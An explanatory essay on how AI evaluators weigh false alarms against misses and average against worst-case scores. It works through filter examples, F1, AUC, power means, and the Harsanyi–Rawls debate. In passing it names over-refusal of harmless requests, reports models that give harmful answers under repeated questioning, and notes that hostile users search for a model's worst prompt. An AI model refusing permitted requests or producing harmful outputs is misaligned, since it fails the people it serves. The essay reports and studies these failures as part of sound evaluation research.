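# How cultures and stakeholder groups weigh errors in AI evaluation: false positives against false negatives, average against worst case

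## The two errors, the two kinds of summary, and what "culture" means here

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn how they behave and whether people should rely on them. Companies run these tests before they release a product, regulators ask for the results, and researchers use the results to compare systems. Much of this testing concerns yes-or-no decisions. A content filter flags a post or leaves it up, a screening program marks an X-ray as suspicious or clear, and a chatbot answers a request or refuses it.

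Any system of this sort can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and its operators can often reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When testers summarize thousands of results in one score, they also have to choose whether to report the system's average or worst-case performance. Both choices depend partly on value judgments, such as how bad it is to delete a joke compared with leaving a threat online. People may judge that differently depending on where they live, what they do for a living, or which error affects them.

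### False alarms and misses

A hypothetical platform receives 10,000 posts, 500 of them harmful. Its filter catches 450 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 380 harmless ones.

| | Filter flags the post | Filter leaves it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Harmless post | 380 (false positives) | 9,120 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 830 | 9,170 | 10,000 |

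A *false positive* is a case the system flags when it should not have, here one of the 380. A *false negative*, or miss, is a case it should have flagged but did not, here one of the 50. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases the system finds, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, here 380 out of 9,500, or 4%.

The filter flags only 4% of harmless posts, but these make up 46% of everything it flags because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one. Both figures are true, so the platform could publish the 4% and an angry user could publish the 46% without either being inaccurate.

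Most filters give each post a score and flag it if the score is above a *threshold*. The sensitivity and false positive rate at a given threshold are the filter's *operating point*. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more posts, both harmful and harmless, so misses might fall from 50 to 20 while wrongful flags rise from 380 to 900. Raising it does the reverse. Neither change makes the filter better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A better filter separates their scores more cleanly, so it could reduce both errors from the original levels, for example to 30 misses and 200 wrongful flags.

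The lower threshold catches 30 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 520 more harmless ones, or about 17 for each extra catch. It is worth using for someone who thinks one miss is as bad as 30 wrongful flags, but not for someone who puts the figure at five. This figure, the number of false positives that together are as bad as one false negative, is the *error weight*, written w.

A shifted threshold is easily mistaken for a better system. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 rewritten instructions on a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic. Eleven of the rewrites changed only the rule for unsure cases, which works much like a threshold. The other 25 came from programs that automatically search for better instructions. The rewrites made the model stricter or more lenient, but none significantly raised its balanced accuracy over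 the whole test. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless cases that the system leaves alone, which comes to 93% for the filter above.

The names of the errors also depend on what the tester calls "positive". If a welfare office turns down an honest claimant, the error is a false positive when its software looks for fraud, but a false negative when it looks for people who qualify. Safety testers of language models usually treat a refusal as the positive, so refusing a harmless request, known as *over-refusal*, counts as a false positive. A tester who treats a helpful answer as the positive would call the same refusal a false negative. Readers therefore need to know what the system was looking for before they can interpret a finding that some group "minds false positives more".

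### Average or worst case

A *summary rule* turns many results into one score. The mean is the familiar one, and the usual alternative is the lowest result, or "worst case". But "worst case" has at least three meanings in research on AI evaluation, and a system can do well under one and badly under another.

Worst case can mean the worst result across groups. The tester scores the system separately for each language, population or category of people and reports the lowest figure, the *worst-group score*. Marchenko and Somov did this for toxicity detection in English, German, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. With the original instruction, the model did worst in Amharic, at 72.1% balanced accuracy. One rewritten instruction raised the Amharic figure by 6.1 points, more than a change in strictness alone could achieve. But the German figure slipped slightly and became the lowest, so the worst-group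 score rose by only 2.4 points, which was less than half the Amharic gain and not statistically significant.

Governments also test models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, found that the safety behaviour of two models varied with the language. Testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere gave the models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages.

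The worst case can also be the worst result across inputs. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.18 on average when each request came in a single wording. Its score fell to 9.38 when only the worst of eleven wordings of each request counted, and rose to 54.86 when only the best counted. The wordings were paraphrases, not attempts to trick the model.

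*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably never show up in a test of 1,000, but it would happen about a thousand times in a day of a billion queries. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. The "worst-query risk" is the highest of these probabilities in a set of queries, and the "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once. Ordinary users mostly create aggregate risk. Hostile users look for the worst query, because once they find it they can send it again.

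The last kind of worst case is the worst result over repeated runs. Language models are partly random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and treats it as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. Many papers report only the success rate for a first attempt, often from a single run.

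*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much that can leave out. Tasks passed on 19.3% of individual runs, but only 13.8% of five-run sequences passed all five. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time. If each run had independently had a 19.3% chance of success, almost no sequence would have passed all five. So most tasks consistently passed or consistently failed, and the inconsistency came from a minority that a single run cannot identify.

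In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that, across the models, agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the other 1%, and still have a good average.

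Safety testers can easily focus on which inputs draw out harm and overlook how a model's answers vary when the input stays fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate axes. Some models that looked safe when asked a harmful question once eventually gave harmful answers when asked it repeatedly. Repeated questioning could also change how the models ranked on safety.

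### Whose culture

The communities that test AI systems differ in how they choose between average and worst case. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms. They use "cultures" to mean the people who carry out evaluations, together with their norms, interests and vocabulary. These people may be researchers, regulators, or companies that deploy a system.

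Benchmarking accounted for 72 of the papers (57%). It gives every system the same standard test and mostly reports aggregates such as mean accuracy. Safety evaluations, or "evals", made up 13 papers (10%) and often look for extremes, commonly through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke the system into bad behaviour. Another ten papers (7.9%) belonged to a tradition that grew out of software verification and concentrates on extremes because it aims to provide guarantees.

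Burden and colleagues hand-picked the papers behind those percentages for variety, and they warn that benchmarking may still be over-represented. The differences between paradigms also don't have to come from different values. Burden and colleagues say that the maker of a self-driving car needs robust guarantees, while someone deploying a classifier for pet photos can probably rely on a benchmark score. The same engineer could do both jobs in turn and use a different summary rule for each.

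In most research on culture and AI, "culture" refers to a country, a language community, a political camp or a profession such as radiology or policing, depending on the study. Stakeholder groups cut across all of these. For example, the person whose post is removed, the person it insulted and a bystander who never saw it may have the same nationality and first language.

Nearly all of these categories are proxies for culture. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology. The main proxy was language in 72.8% of them, a country or region in 22.2%, and something else in only 5%. Such groups often contain several cultures. English speakers, for example, include Nigerians and New Zealanders. The papers also cover languages unevenly. Among those that compared at most ten languages, more than half included English and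 about a third included Chinese, while 104 of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times.

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues that proxies for culture are useful but partial, and that a test can look cross-cultural while covering only one thin slice of culture, such as answers to a questionnaire on national values. That seems right, and it limits what any comparison can show. A gap between German and Amharic scores is evidence about how a system performs in the two languages, but on its own it is not evidence about what German or Ethiopian users would want the system to do.

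### Labels, weights and skill

Two groups can reach different verdicts on the same system for reasons other than the obvious one, which is that they hold different values. These other reasons call for different remedies.

The groups may disagree about the cases themselves, which is called *labelling disagreement*. Two moderators, for example, may disagree about whether a joke about a religious festival is harmful. They could agree completely on how bad it is to miss a harmful post and still score the filter differently, because they are checking it against different labels.

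They may also agree on every label but disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, two moderators looking at the table above may both accept that 500 of the posts are harmful. One wants the lower threshold because threats drive people off the platform, while the other wants to keep the current one because wrongful removals silence people who did nothing wrong. This is a *weighting disagreement*, which more careful labelling will not settle.

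A difference in skill can look like a difference in values. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, an account of joint tests by national institutes, reports that human language experts helped find errors in automated scoring. If an automated judge misreads one language more often than another, the results will show a gap between language communities that is unrelated to what either community values.

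Institutions can also make people seem to weigh the two errors differently than they do. A doctor who could be sued for missing a tumour but faces no penalty for an unnecessary follow-up test has good reason to order more follow-ups, whatever they privately think of the two errors.

Error counts can partly distinguish these explanations. If one team of moderators misses fewer harmful posts than another but removes more harmless ones, it has probably set a lower threshold for removal, either because it weighs misses more heavily or because its employer does. If it makes more of both errors, poor skill is the likelier explanation. But both inferences require an answer key that everyone accepts. A moderator who removes exactly the posts that her own community considers harmful will seem to remove too many if the key is written by someone whose community considers fewer posts harmful.

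## What price each metric puts on an error

Even if everyone agrees on which posts are harmful, testers still have to combine the counts of misses and false alarms to decide whether one filter is better than another, or good enough to use. That requires a figure for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Testers who never write this figure down still use one, because it is built into their metric.

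### How sure is sure enough

The argument is older than AI evaluation. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector should want very good evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but needs much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

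The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name *inductive risk* to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts. The seven experts who examined them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, disagreed so often that they decided how to classify the slides by majority vote.

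A pathologist examining rat livers for tumours caused by dioxin will report few false tumours if they call every borderline growth harmless, but they will miss some real ones. Dioxin then looks safer than it is, and the public may be harmed. Calling every borderline growth cancerous has the opposite effect, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding the dose from pathologists normally helps, because their leanings then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It could not fully work here because the higher doses caused other liver damage, which an expert could recognise on the slide.

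People can also weigh errors earlier, when they label data for an AI system. A moderator who marks doubtful posts as harmful "to be safe" is treating a missed harmful post as worse than a harmless post wrongly flagged. So some disagreements about labels are disagreements about how to weigh errors, and an evaluator who sees only the finished labels can't tell which ones.

Conclusions drawn from test scores carry inductive risk too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes and scored poorly. If readers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may make less effective and less consistent policy. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

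### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought scientists should avoid the problem by reporting how probable each hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leaving the decision to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe for every use would fail one of them, so the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

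Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that saying the probability is 95% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 95%, again on uncertain evidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his own position, but he didn't think they could save Rudner's.

Jeffrey's advice works well for an AI evaluator when each user can act separately. Two hospitals can buy the same diagnostic model, receive the same probabilities and set different thresholds. The evaluator can at least publish both error counts instead of a single score. But a leaderboard gives everyone the same ranking, a regulator approves a product for everyone or no one, and a platform usually runs one filter over posts by people who weigh the errors differently. In these cases the doctor and the vet have to share one decision, and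 somebody has to choose how much each error counts in it.

Douglas adds that a user who receives only a probability can't undo the judgments that went into it, such as how the pathologists treated borderline slides. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Evaluators who report to a regulator are in much the same position.

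### When to flag

Once someone has chosen w, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Take a post that has probability p of being harmful, and let one false positive cost 1 unit, so that one miss costs w units. Flagging the post is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it is harmful, which gives an expected cost of pw. Flagging is at least as cheap when pw ≥ 1 − p, or

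p ≥ 1/(1 + w).

Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad (w = 1) should flag at a probability of 0.5 or more. If a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive (w = 10), the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 0.09. If it is a tenth as bad (w = 1/10), the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. A court would use roughly this last threshold if it took literally Blackstone's ratio, the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

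Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) derive the same rule in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* by minimising the total cost over a whole population. They scale the two costs to add up to 1, so the best threshold equals the false positive's share, 1/(1 + w). They also list what this simple version leaves out: correct decisions may have costs, some misses may be worse than others, and the total cost may not be the sum of the individual costs. For example, a user might tolerate one wrongful removal but leave the platform after the fifth. The rule also requires *calibrated* scores, meaning that, for example, about 30% of the posts a filter scores at 0.3 should turn out to be harmful.

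A small change in w can reverse the decision for every patient. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, imagine patients who each have a 45% to 49% chance of being sick. Declaring them all healthy makes the fewest errors but misses every sick person. With the same medical evidence, raising w from 1 to 1.25 lowers the threshold to 0.44, so the test should flag every patient.

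The formula can also be used to work out the weight from a threshold. If an operator flags posts with a probability of t or higher, the implied weight w is (1 − t)/t. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook used this idea to check whether systems made the same trade-off for different groups of people. The team measured the "prevalence at the threshold", the share of real positives among cases that score right at the cutoff. If one in five posts at the cutoff is harmful, the operator accepts four wrongful flags for each extra catch, so w is 4. If the share is one in two for another group's posts, w is only 1 for that group. The team left it to the people responsible for products and policy to decide what the trade-off *should* be. An implied weight only describes how a system behaves, and it may come from a default setting that nobody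 thought about.

### Two filters and a reversed ranking

Filter A is the filter from the opening example. Filter B, tested on the same 10,000 posts, misses more harmful posts than filter A but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 50 | 150 |
| False positives | 380 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Total cost if w = 1 | 430 | 245 |
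| Total cost if w = 10 | 880 | 1,595 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the filter handles correctly. *F1* combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are really harmful. It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure, and it works out as

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Researchers often use F1 when real cases are rare, because accuracy can then be nearly meaningless. A filter that flagged nothing at all would be 95% accurate here, almost as good as filter A.

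B scores higher on both accuracy and F1. The weighted error total is 380 + 50w for A and 95 + 150w for B. B wrongly flags 285 fewer harmless posts but misses 100 more harmful ones, so the two filters are equally good when w is 2.85, and A is better when w is higher. A group that sets w at 10 would therefore choose the wrong filter if it relied on either metric, and its weighted error total would be 81% higher than with A. The agreement between accuracy and F1 only shows that both give a miss little weight, though the group might find it reassuring.

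In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at OpenText, a software company, make the same complaint about software that detects attacks. They note that missing ransomware can cost several orders of magnitude more than having an analyst investigate a false alarm. For port scanning, where an intruder probes a network for ways in, the costs may be similar, or the false alarm may cost more. On five datasets, they chose thresholds by total cost instead of F1, which saved 49% on average and up to 86% where the two errors had unequal costs. Some saving was bound to appear because they measured success by the quantity they had minimised, but its size suggests that thresholds chosen by F1 can cost far more than necessary.

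### The weights inside accuracy, F1 and F-beta

Every error lowers accuracy by the same amount, so its implied weight w is always 1. Hand and colleagues cite a survey of studies comparing classifiers, in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates (100% minus accuracy). It is hard to believe that the two errors were equally bad in nearly all of those applications. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says that, for convenience, researchers assume that both errors are equally bad.

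The weight in F1 is stranger, because it depends on how good the filter is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, with calibrated scores, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that highest F1. The reason is easy to see if the formula is rewritten as

F1 = 2TP/(number of harmful posts + number of flagged posts).

Flagging one more post adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, 2p to the top. That raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p must be above F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets the same result with calculus. The best threshold for that paper's replacement metric is half the precision, so the metric's implied weight also varies.

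Setting F1/2 equal to 1/(1 + w) gives w = 2/F1 − 1. If the best attainable F1 is 1, w is 1. It is about 1.7 at filter B's score of 0.74, 3 at a score of 0.5, and 9 at a score of 0.2. So the worse the filter, the more heavily F1 weights a miss relative to a false alarm. Stakeholders don't weigh errors this way, because a threat that stays online does the same damage whether the filter that missed it was good or bad.

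F1 penalizes a miss more than a false positive, though it is commonly described as treating the two equally. Marwah and colleagues describe it that way, but their algebra shows that 1/F1 − 1 is proportional to (FP + FN)/TP. A miss adds one to the numerator and subtracts one from the denominator, while a false positive only adds one to the numerator.

Lipton and colleagues point out several awkward consequences. F1 can't exceed 1, so its best threshold can't exceed 0.5. In terms of w, this means F1 can't represent the view that a false alarm is worse than a miss. If a filter is useless and gives every post the same score, flagging everything maximizes expected F1. Whether to flag a post with a 10% chance of being harmful also depends on the other posts in the batch. It should be flagged if every other post is less likely to be harmful, but not if it arrives with many posts that each have a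 50% chance, because the threshold is then about one third. An author could fairly object to having a post removed because of the other posts in its batch.

*F-beta* is a version of F1 with an adjustable setting, β. Values above 1 give sensitivity more influence. Lipton and colleagues note that their results extend to F-beta. The same reasoning puts the best threshold at F-beta/(1 + β²), which makes w equal to (1 + β²)/F-beta − 1. With β = 2, the usual choice for people who worry about misses, w is at least 4, and filter A beats filter B by 0.80 to 0.72. Any β above about 1.34 puts A ahead. But β² equals w only for a perfect filter, so a group that knows its w can't just set β to the square root of w. Marwah and colleagues say that practitioners usually avoid the weighted version because they can't see how to convert costs into a value of β.

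Balanced accuracy also implicitly weights the two errors. Each miss lowers sensitivity by 1/500, while each false positive lowers the share of harmless posts left alone by only 1/9,500. One miss therefore counts as much as 19 false positives.

| Metric | Implied w | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| F1 | 2/F1 − 1 (1.7 at B's score) | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| F-beta with β = 2 | 5/F-beta − 1 (5.3 at A's score) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
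| Balanced accuracy | Harmless posts per harmful post (19) | 93.0% | 84.5% |

The ranking of real classifiers also depends on the metric. Hand and colleagues ranked four standard methods on two public datasets by ten metrics, and the order could change radically from one metric to the next. Net benefit, a score used in medicine, at least requires the user to state first how much weight a false positive gets relative to a false negative.

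### The argument over AUC

One popular metric seems to avoid weighing one kind of error against the other, because the tester doesn't have to pick a threshold or a weight. It is the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, or *AUC*. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUC is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

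Hand argued in 2009 that AUC nevertheless contains weights, and that they differ between classifiers. For each value of w, some threshold gives the lowest weighted error. A tester who doesn't know w can average these lowest errors over the range of weights that seem plausible. Hand showed that AUC amounts to such an average, except that the classifier's own scores determine how much each weight counts. With calibrated scores, a filter's AUC comes mainly from weights around 9 if it puts most posts near 0.1, and mainly from weights around 1 if it puts most near 0.5. Hand compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on how tall each person is. He said that how bad a miss is depends on the problem and can't change with the software.

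His alternative, the *H measure*, averages over the same range of weights for every classifier. Users who have a view about how much each error matters should supply their own range, and others can use a default. The 2009 default centred on weighting the two errors equally. Hand and Anagnostopoulos now recommend one whose peak depends on how common the two classes are. For the 10,000 posts, the peak would be at w = 19. Both defaults are guesses about what people care about, but they are explicit, so anyone can object to them.

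Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on the unrealistic assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs. Many users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on the test data may not be the best on new data. Flach and colleagues instead used the score of a randomly drawn case as the threshold, then averaged evenly over every way of dividing the cost between the two errors. Under those assumptions, the expected cost falls in a straight line as AUC rises. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, it is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. This method applies the same weights to every classifier, which removes the incoherence. They also noted that the H measure's default weighting was no less arbitrary than an even spread.

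Both sides' mathematics is correct, but they disagree about how people set thresholds. Hand's objection holds for a user who sets the threshold to fit the costs, as a careful hospital or platform would. The reply justifies using AUC when someone has no idea how others will use the classifier, but it relies on a peculiar user who sets the threshold at random. For that user, even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4.

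The reply also doesn't make AUC neutral between stakeholders. Under an even spread, half of the average comes from weights below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only about 9% comes from weights above 10. For a group with a w of 10 or more, almost all of the score would reflect other people's priorities. This matters because it seems unusual for one classifier to be better at every threshold. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier was best at every threshold on only one dataset.

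AUC is common in criminal justice, where courts and probation services use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to detain, supervise or release. A positive is a prediction that the person will be arrested again. A false positive can mean detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative can mean releasing someone who goes on to hurt someone else. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, scanned the reports that agencies use to validate these tools and found that they mostly give AUC or simple correlations. A report on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not mention false positives or false negatives, and one from New York State gave AUC figures but neither error rate. Russell doesn't say how many reports he read, so this is an informed impression, not a systematic review.

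He also describes why officials might tend to intervene too much. Needless detention harms many people separately, while one terrible crime by someone officials released harms the whole community and is much more visible. Readers can't tell from AUC alone whether a tool has the same tendency. Russell adds that common machine-learning software gives both classes a weight of 1 unless the user changes it, and that keeping the default is also a value judgment.

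### Carrying a metric to another country

The number of errors depends on the quality of the system and on the *base rate*, which is how common real cases are. Wrongful flags made up 46% of filter A's total, and that share would be higher if harmful posts were rarer. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent payments and 99% of legitimate ones, yet 91% of its flags are wrong when one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

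Suppose other countries use filters A and B, and only the share of harmful posts differs. A still finds 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, and B still finds 70% and wrongly flags 1%. Each row below again covers 10,000 posts.

| Harmful posts | A: misses, false positives | B: misses, false positives | A is better if w is above | Higher accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
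| 1% | 10, 396 | 30, 99 | 14.85 | B |
| 5% | 50, 380 | 150, 95 | 2.85 | B |
| 20% | 200, 320 | 600, 80 | 0.6 | A |

A group with w = 10 should choose A in the second and third countries but B in the first, where harmful posts are so rare that the extra ones A catches don't justify its extra false alarms. For this group, accuracy and F1 rank the right filter higher in two of the three countries, but the wrong one in the country the example started with. A company that chose its metric because it worked in one market would have no reason to expect it to work in another.

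Balanced accuracy and AUC would stay the same in all three countries, but balanced accuracy would do so only because its implied weight changes, from 99 in the first country to 19 in the second and 4 in the third. Hand thinks a measure of loss has to depend on base rates, because real losses do. Flach and colleagues prefer to combine base rates and misclassification costs into a single quantity, which they call skew, and average over it. Their approach suits a tester who knows neither, but a regulator who knows how common harmful posts are in her country would discard useful information by using it.

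A threshold that suits one country may not suit another either. Suppose a company calibrates a filter's scores in the country where 5% of posts are harmful, then uses it in the country where 1% are. If harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same in both places, a post with a score of 0.20 has a 20% chance of being harmful in the first country but only about a 4.6% chance in the second. Someone with w = 10, who should flag posts with at least a 9% chance of being harmful, would want the post removed in the first country and left up in the second.

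The base rate may be unreliable. Russell cites a study of a youth risk tool in Virginia in which 19.9% of White youth and 33.0% of Black youth returned to the justice system. He argues that such gaps partly reflect where and how police make arrests, so the predictions of a tool trained to predict arrests reflect those practices too. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness whenever "harmful" means "reported by users" or "illegal under local law". Two regulators could therefore demand different thresholds for the same filter even if they agree on how many wrongful removals one missed threat is worth.

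## What the mean, the minimum and the rules between them reward

A metric such as F1 sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Testers who have one score for each language, country or task also need a summary rule to combine the scores, and that rule sets how much a point gained by one group counts relative to a point lost by another.

### Two assistants in five languages

Suppose a ministry in a country with five languages has to buy one AI assistant. It tests two assistants, A and B, in all five languages.

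| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 | Language 5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 50 | 83 | 50 |
| B | 84 | 82 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

If the ministry buys A instead of B, speakers of languages 1 to 4 get an assistant that scores 9 to 11 points higher, and speakers of language 5 get one that scores 25 points lower. A wins on the mean because the four gains total 40 points, which outweighs the loss of 25. B wins on the minimum because only language 5 counts there.

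The two rules also give developers different incentives. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default in prominent test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. It works out that a developer can reach first place under the mean with the least effort by training for the datasets that promise the largest gains until the total covers the deficit. B's mean over five languages is 3 points behind, so its developer needs 15 extra points to draw level, and all of them could come from the language that B already handles best. Under the minimum, A's developer can raise its score only by improving language 5.

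### Between the mean and the minimum

The *power mean* turns the choice between these rules into a sliding scale. For n scores x₁ to xₙ and a setting p, it is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which F1 also uses. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), and as p falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) proposes adjusting p to make an evaluation stricter or more lenient.

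| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 83.0 | 80.0 | A |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 80.9 | 79.9 | A |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 78.3 | 79.9 | B |
| Mean of the worst four languages | 80.0 | 79.0 | A |
| Mean of the worst three | 76.0 | 78.0 | B |
| Mean of the worst two | 69.0 | 77.0 | B |
| Minimum | 50.0 | 75.0 | B |

The ranking reverses at a p of about −0.39. A one-point gain in a language with score x raises the power mean in proportion to x^(p − 1), so lower values of p give more weight to low scores. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, notes that the weight under the harmonic mean (p = −1) is proportional to 1/x². Under that mean, a point in language 5 is worth 3.6 times as much as a point in language 1 for assistant A.

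These weights depend on where the scale starts. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, notes that combining scores assumes they are comparable, and that a result on a scale of 0 to 10,000 will swamp one on a scale of 0 to 1. The starting point matters even when every score is a percentage. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 91 languages with four-option exam questions, so guessing earns about 25%. If the ministry's test had the same format and the ministry subtracted 25 points from every score, the geometric means would be 54.5 for A and 54.9 for B, so B would now win instead of A. The winners by the ordinary mean and the minimum would not change.

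The other rules in the table are *tail averages*. The tester chooses a share of cases, such as the worst 40%, and averages only those. In finance, where the cases are possible losses, this is called conditional value at risk. A share of 100% gives the ordinary mean, and a small enough share gives the minimum. If part of a language can count, A wins when the share is above 72% and B wins when it is below. A tail average is easier to explain than a power mean, and subtracting 25 from every score wouldn't change its ranking. But it ignores all gains outside the tail, and someone has to choose the share.

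### Harsanyi, Rawls and priority to the worse off

Economists and philosophers have debated the same choice for decades, but about people's welfare rather than test scores. John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with an equal chance of speaking each of the five languages can expect a score of 83 from A and 80 from B, which seems to favour A.

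Harsanyi also proved that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the value of an outcome to society must be a weighted sum of its value to individuals. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, apply this tradition to language models and stress that the mathematics doesn't determine the weights, so making them equal is a further choice.

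The usual objection to the average is that it lets many small gains outweigh one group's large loss. A more basic problem for AI evaluation is that Harsanyi was averaging benefits, while a leaderboard averages scores. Suppose an assistant is useless below a score of 70 and good enough above it. Then A benefits speakers of four languages and B benefits speakers of all five, so someone who followed Harsanyi would choose B. Two officials could therefore disagree about A and B because they view fairness differently, or because they disagree about how useful an assistant that scores 50 is. User research could settle the disagreement about usefulness, but not the one about fairness.

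John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he didn't let them assume equal odds. He thought that with so much at stake and no probabilities to rely on, they would want the worst position to be as good as possible. Harsanyi replied that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so using his principle to buy software takes it beyond its original purpose.

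The minimum has a similar flaw. An assistant that scored 76 in every language would beat B by one point on the minimum, even though it would be worse in four of the five languages. Gains in the lowest-scoring language also stop counting once another language becomes the lowest. This is why, in Marchenko and Somov's toxicity tests, the worst-group score rose by less than half as much as the Amharic score.

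Choudhury and Deshpande defend the minimum without relying on Rawls. A buyer may want the best weighted average but not know the right weights, perhaps because demand for each language will change. If the buyer prepares for the least favourable weights, all the weight falls on the assistant's worst language, and the weighted average becomes the minimum. This is a good argument for a buyer who knows nothing about future demand, but it is weaker for a ministry that knows a good deal about it from a recent census.

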